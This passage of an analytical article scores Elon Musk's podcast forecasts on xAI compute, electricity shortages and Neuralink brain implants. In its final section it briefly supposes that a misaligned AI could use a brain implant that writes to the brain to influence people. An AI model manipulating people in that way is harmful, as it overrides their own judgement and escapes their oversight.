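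Musk told Fridman that he favoured open-sourcing models after a slight delay, perhaps six months. xAI released the first Grok's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, in March 2024, about four months after its launch. It took a year to release Grok 2's weights, under a licence that banned people from using them to train other models. Musk then said that Grok 3's weights would follow in about six months, which would also have been a year after that model's launch. xAI met the target for the only model that existed when Musk set it, but soon abandoned that pace.

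The release was also only partly open, because xAI published the weights without the training data. Musk told Fridman that the weights file is just "a bunch of numbers" and that most of the software work goes into selecting the data.

### From chips to electricity

Musk's best AI forecasts were about electrical equipment. In November 2023 he told Fridman that a shortage of chips was holding AI back. He expected a shortage of voltage transformers to become the main constraint in about a year, followed by general electricity shortages in about two. A data center may receive power at 300,000 volts, which transformers and other equipment must reduce to less than one volt for the chips.

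By episode 438, xAI was having power trouble of its own. It was training on a cluster in Memphis designed for 100,000 chips. The chips worked in step, so their power demand could swing by 10 or 20 megawatts several times a second. Musk told Fridman he had a call with the team about it in a few hours.

Across the industry, though, chips were still scarce when the first deadline arrived. In November 2024, Nvidia said demand for its new Blackwell chips would exceed supply for several quarters. A month later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft was short of power, not chips. By November 2025 he was warning of chips sitting in inventory because the company had nowhere to plug them in. Musk had predicted that situation almost exactly, so his transformer forecast counts as late rather than missed. Transformers were already scarce when he spoke.

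Musk's electricity forecast came true on schedule. PJM, the largest US grid operator, pays power plants to be available in future years. The price it pays rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27, the maximum allowed, and PJM's independent monitor blamed data centers for much of the increase. Companies building data centers could not get the power they wanted, although a strict reader could object that the lights stayed on.

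Musk's reasoning was weaker than his forecast. He told Fridman that electricity, transport and heating each account for about a third of energy use, so electrifying everything would triple electricity demand. But electric cars and heat pumps need far less energy than engines and boilers. If they need a third as much, demand would rise by about two-thirds. He also expected transport and heating to add much more demand than AI in the short term, but data centers caused the tight electricity supply.

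In early 2026, on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison of the payments company Stripe, Musk said that chip output was growing exponentially while electricity output outside China was almost flat. He estimated that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need about a gigawatt of generating capacity, or 3 kilowatts each, including networking, spare generators and enough cooling for the hottest hour of the year. He said manufacturers had sold out of gas turbines through 2030 because only three companies cast the blades and vanes.

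To get a gigawatt for its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, xAI had to link many turbines and build a power plant across the state line in Mississippi. Musk's proposed solution is to put data centers in orbit, which he predicted would be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months. That forecast, also made outside Fridman's podcast, is open until early 2029.

### Does the most compute win?

xAI expanded its computing power as fast as Musk had said it would. It trained the first Grok on 8,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and in November 2023 he told Fridman that its compute would more than double every couple of months. Ten months later, xAI had 100,000 H100s, each about three times as powerful as an A100. That is a 40-fold increase, or a doubling every 1.9 months.

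In episode 438, Musk told Fridman that to win at AI, a company needs the most powerful training compute and has to increase it faster than everyone else. Otherwise, he said, "Your AI will be worse." He accepted that talent and data also matter, but compared compute to the engine of a Formula 1 car, arguing that even the best driver loses with half the horsepower.

In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI identified Musk's Colossus 2 as the AI data center with the most computing capacity in the world. But the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

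Musk could argue that a company's total computing power matters, rather than the size of its largest site. Google, which designs its own AI chips, probably has the most computing power overall, and it makes one of the best models. But much of any company's computing power goes to answering users instead of training, and Anthropic's models match or beat Google's even though Anthropic rents much of its capacity, some of it from Google. Anthropic has neither the largest site nor the largest total, so Musk's rule fails on either measure.

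A weaker version of the rule that the company with the most compute wins still holds. Every leading company has enormous computing power, and xAI's spending took it from nothing to the top of several benchmarks with Grok 4 in about two years. GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 a month later. Musk had told Fridman that if xAI reached AGI first, its rivals would be no more than a year behind, which is hard to reconcile with the original rule.

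## Neuralink: patients, bits per second and merging with AI

Musk expects AI to outthink everyone, and he hopes brain implants will help people keep up. Neuralink's first implant is much more modest, a brain-computer interface that lets paralyzed people move a cursor by thinking about it.

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, 16 on each of 64 flexible threads, according to jeffliulab's *Neuralink PRIME Study*. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon cuts out a disc of skull and a robot sews the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When the patient tries to move a hand, the electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons, and software turns that activity into cursor movements.

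At the time of episode 438, in August 2024, two people had the implant. Musk told Fridman that 10 to 15% of the electrodes were working in the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, and about 400 electrodes were working in the second.

The table scores his Neuralink claims. BPS stands for bits per second.

| Episode | Claim | Due | Verdict | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Implants will treat autism, schizophrenia and memory loss | Undated | Cannot be scored | – |
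| 49 | Implants might let people merge with AI | Undated | Cannot be scored | – |
| 438 | Ten patients in total (target) | End of 2024 | Late | – |
| 438 | Results will get better with each patient | Each implant | Missed | – |
| 438 | The first patient reached twice the world record | At once | On time | – |
| 438 | A user outperforms a professional gamer | August 2026 | Missed | 0.25 |
| 438 | 100 BPS, then 1,000 | Undated | Cannot be scored | – |
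| 438 | Perhaps a megabit per second | August 2029 | Open | – |
| 438 | Paralyzed users communicate faster than able-bodied people (target) | Undated | Cannot be scored | – |
| 438 | Blindsight will let blind people see | Undated | Cannot be scored | – |
| 438 | People average less than one bit per second | At once | Cannot be scored | – |
| 438 | Hundreds of millions of users | August 2044 | Open | – |

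### From two patients to thirty

Neuralink finished 2024 with three patients instead of the ten Musk had forecast. The tenth patient received an implant in August 2025, eight months late, according to ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a table kept by fans. Musk had said the pace depended partly on regulators.

Neuralink had given investors much the same target as the one on the podcast. Its 2023 plan, which ElonX reproduces, was for 11 patients by the end of 2024, 38 by the end of 2025 and 117 by the end of 2026. It had 19 at the end of 2025. In November 2026 the company put the total at more than 30, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

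That month the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let Neuralink start a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. The implant is still experimental.

Musk forecast hundreds of millions of users within a couple of decades, which means by about 2044. To grow from about 30 users to 200 million, Neuralink would have to double the number roughly every nine months for almost 18 years. It beat that pace in 2025 and fell behind it in 2026. Cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, took nearly four decades to reach a million.

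In 2019 Musk told Fridman that Neuralink's implant operation had to become as automated as LASIK eye surgery, because there could never be enough neurosurgeons. In June 2026 Neuralink reported a step in that direction, its first operation to push the threads through the dura, the brain's tough outer covering, instead of opening it.

### Is it safe?

The worst known problem came in the weeks after surgery, when some of the implant's threads retracted from Arbaugh's brain and his daily best score fell from about 8 BPS to about 2. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that his score recovered after engineers made the software more sensitive to the remaining signals.

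By January 2026 Neuralink had 21 participants and reported no serious adverse events among them, according to LatestLY. That is encouraging, but 21 people are too few to rule out a substantial risk. If each person had a 13% chance of a serious event, the chance of seeing none would still be 5%. Most of the 21 had also had the implant for less than a year. Neuralink told volunteers in its *PRIME Study Brochure* (2023) that the study would last about six years, so even the first patient won't complete it until about 2030.

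Musk told Fridman that it might be time to consider giving implants to healthy people once thousands of people had used them for years with minimal risk, which is a sensible condition.

### What a bit per second measures

BPS measures how fast a person can pass choices to a computer. In Neuralink's test, one square in a grid lights up and the user has to move the cursor there and select it. Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, used this formula:

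BPS = log₂(N − 1) × (correct − incorrect selections) / seconds

N is the number of squares. Picking one square out of many conveys more information than picking one out of a few, and the logarithm measures that information in bits. Each wrong selection cancels a right one, as if the user had to press backspace. The formula uses N − 1 because one square is counted as the backspace key.

Neuralink's grid is 30 by 30, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. With 900 squares, each net correct selection is worth log₂(899), or about 9.8 bits. Someone who gets 52 right and 3 wrong in a minute scores (52 − 3) × 9.8 / 60, or about 8 bits per second.

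Arbaugh reached 4.6 bits per second in his first research session, 8.0 by May 2024 and 9.51 by that July. Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 in October 2026, after training its software on 50,000 hours of brain recordings. Able-bodied people typically score 8 to 10 with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), so the best implant user is now slightly faster than an ordinary mouse user. The best mouse score at Neuralink is 17.1.

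Musk also said that Arbaugh had doubled the world record. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* found it unclear which record he meant. The claim holds up if he said "eight bits per second", because the best of the three participants in the study by Pandarinath and colleagues averaged 3.7. However, this comparison favors Neuralink because it sets one person's best score against another's average.

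His prediction that the results were "obviously going to get better with each one" did worse. By ElonX's count, the third patient's best score was 5.5 bits per second and the ninth's was 4.93, both well below Arbaugh's. Lower scores don't mean the implants were worse, since patients differ in their injuries and in how much they practise, but they do show that results don't automatically improve from one patient to the next.

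### Could an implant reach a megabit?

On Neuralink's grid, a megabit (a million bits) per second would take about 102,000 correct selections every second, far more than any screen could display. Scoring Musk's forecast in 2029 will therefore require a different test.

Going from 8 BPS to a megabit per second in five years means doubling the speed 17 times, or about once every three and a half months. In the two years after the interview, the record rose from 9.51 to 11.32 BPS, about a quarter of one doubling. To reach a megabit per second in the remaining three years, Neuralink would have to double the record every two months.

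Musk expected most of the gain to come from extra electrodes. If speed rose in proportion to their number, reaching a megabit per second would take about 90 million of them. More electrodes may well pick up more signal, as Neuralink researchers reported in January 2026 that the number of independent patterns they could detect in the motor cortex kept growing as they recorded more neurons. But those patterns are only useful for communication if the person can control them.

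*Think Fast*, a paper from Neuralink's rival Paradromics, has already reported more than 200 bits per second for its own implant, on a different test. The researchers played sounds to sheep and identified the sounds from the animals' brain activity. This shows how much information the device can carry, but the sheep weren't choosing anything. If Neuralink adopted a test like this, Musk could truthfully announce 100 bits per second without any patient communicating faster.

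### The professional gamer

Musk told Fridman that someone with a Neuralink implant would outperform a professional gamer by August 2026. Of the dated Neuralink forecasts he gave Fridman, only this one has come due, and Neuralink has announced no such result. Arbaugh beats his friends at some games, and a patient might beat a professional at a slow game such as chess, but Musk was talking about quick reactions.

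An implant could shorten reaction time slightly, because it bypasses the nerves and muscles between the brain and the mouse. A signal takes only about 20 milliseconds to travel from the motor cortex to the hand, out of a total reaction time of 200 or more. Bypassing the muscles saves some more time, but decoding the brain signals uses up part of the saving. Most of the reaction time is spent seeing the target and deciding what to do, which the implant doesn't speed up.

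### Speech

Musk thought it likely that an implant could let someone like Stephen Hawking communicate as fast as Musk and Fridman were talking. No implant has done that yet, but other research groups have come closer than Neuralink has with its cursor. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded a paralyzed woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation, and got about one word in four wrong.

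Accuracy has since improved a great deal. A man with ALS has used an implant from the University of California, Davis, for two years, speaking with 99% accuracy and working full time (Constantin, 2026, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*). Other patients type with their thoughts at up to 22 words a minute (Scientific American, *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*). Neuralink has its own speech trial and presented early data in October 2026.

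### Blindsight

In episode 438, Musk said Neuralink's second product would be Blindsight, an implant for people who are completely blind. A camera would send images to electrodes in the visual cortex, and the electrodes would stimulate neurons to make the person see spots of light.

Musk gave Fridman no date for the first Blindsight implants, but in June 2025 he said elsewhere that they would come within six to twelve months. AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight* reported in October 2026 that this period had ended without one. On 3 December Musk said that the first was imminent, according to *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* by zhangguanghua (2026), who expects it by the end of the year. The FDA gave Blindsight a "breakthrough" designation in 2024, which speeds up its review but doesn't mean that the device works. Neuralink's speech implant has reached patients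 before Blindsight.

Other groups are ahead here too. In October 2026 Rush University Medical Center in Chicago announced that a third blind patient had received a visual-cortex implant developed at the Illinois Institute of Technology. The developers compare its effect to looking through the holes of a colander, according to *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* (Laws, 2026). Patients still need a cane or a guide dog. *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Science Corp can now sell an eye implant in Europe. That implant works through the retina, so it can't help people who have lost their eyes or optic nerves.

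Musk accepted that Blindsight's first images would be low-resolution. He then suggested that adjusting the electric field between 10,000 electrodes might give the effect of a megapixel or more. Some cochlear implants do steer current between two electrodes to create a sensation in between. But 10,000 electrodes can set only 10,000 independent values at a time, and a megapixel image has a million.

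### Autism, schizophrenia and memory

In 2019 Musk told Fridman that Neuralink would "at first" solve many brain diseases, and he named autism, schizophrenia and memory loss. Neuralink's trials cover paralysis and speech, with vision to follow, but none covers the three conditions he named.

Difficulty partly explains this. A spinal cord injury cuts the connection between a working motor cortex and the body, so engineers know which signal is missing and roughly where to find it. No similar break is known to cause autism or schizophrenia, and many autistic people don't regard autism as a disease to solve. By 2024 Musk had put paralysis and blindness first, with schizophrenia, seizures and memory later. Treating seizures is the most plausible of the later goals, since the FDA approved another company's implant for epilepsy in 2013.

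### The case for merging

Musk's long-term aim is what he calls "AI human symbiosis". His argument runs like this:

1. AI will become much more intelligent than people.
2. People communicate so slowly that such an AI would have trouble paying attention to them.
3. Implants can make human communication vastly faster.
4. Implants would therefore help keep AI aligned with what people want.

For the second step, he compared an AI that communicates at terabits per second with a person who communicates at a few bits per second. He said that talking to the person would be "like talking to a tree" for the AI. He also calculated that people average less than one bit per second, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens in a day.

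This treats each token as a single bit, when most words carry several. In 2007 the psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues estimated from recordings of students that people speak about 16,000 words a day. A word carries roughly 5 bits if the listener can use the context to guess it, or 10 if not:

16,000 × 5 / 86,400 ≈ 0.9 bits per second

16,000 × 10 / 86,400 ≈ 1.9 bits per second

So Musk may be right, but not for the reason he gave. The average is also a poor measure of what people can do, because it includes sleep and silence. Someone talking at 150 words a minute produces 12.5 to 25 bits per second under the same assumptions.

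### Is thought itself too slow?

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology object to the third step. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), they estimated how fast people process information in tasks such as typing, speaking and solving a Rubik's cube, and repeatedly got figures of around 10 bits per second. They suggested that Musk could use a telephone instead, because a faster connection would not carry any more information if thought itself runs at that speed.

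Paradromics, which has a commercial interest in brain implants, answered that coordinating the body's joints takes about 465 bits per second. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski also replied that the estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out the fast, unconscious control of movement. The demands of controlling movement are a good reason to build better implants for robotic arms, but a weaker reason to merge with AI, because people would mostly want to tell an AI their goals and decisions, which come from slow, deliberate thinking.

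A better reply is Musk's point to Fridman that the brain works hard to compress ideas into a few syllables, which the listener then has to unpack, losing much of the meaning. An implant might send a mental image or a feeling directly. But nobody has shown that a brain holds a detailed thought in a form that a computer could read before the person has worked it out. The scores so far fit Zheng and Meister's view, since the best implant user scores in the same range as people using a mouse. They don't prove it, because the record was still rising in 2026 as the software improved.

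### Would a faster connection keep AI aligned?

Even if implants did make people much faster, the AI would still have to care what they wanted. Musk told Fridman in 2019 that the cortex works constantly to satisfy the limbic system, which he treats as the source of basic drives, even though the limbic system is much less intelligent and doesn't understand what the cortex is doing. It directs the cortex with crude signals such as hunger and tiredness. On this account, a simple mind can direct a much smarter one over a slow connection, provided the smarter one already wants to serve it. Whether an AI has that motive depends on how companies train it.

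Faster communication could still help by letting people correct an AI more often and explain their wishes in more detail, so an aligned AI would make fewer mistakes. It would be of little use against a misaligned AI, and an implant that could also write to the brain would give that AI a new way to influence people.

Neuralink also looks late by Musk's own timeline. He said in 2019 that people needed a brain interface before superhuman AI arrived, "or at least not long after it", but he now expects AI to be smarter than any person by 2027, when Neuralink may have only dozens of users. Arbaugh's implant moves a cursor, and he reads a chatbot's answers on a screen, although Vance wrote that he would have AI "fused right into his brain". Musk conceded in episode 438 that Neuralink would not be a panacea for the dangers of AI.
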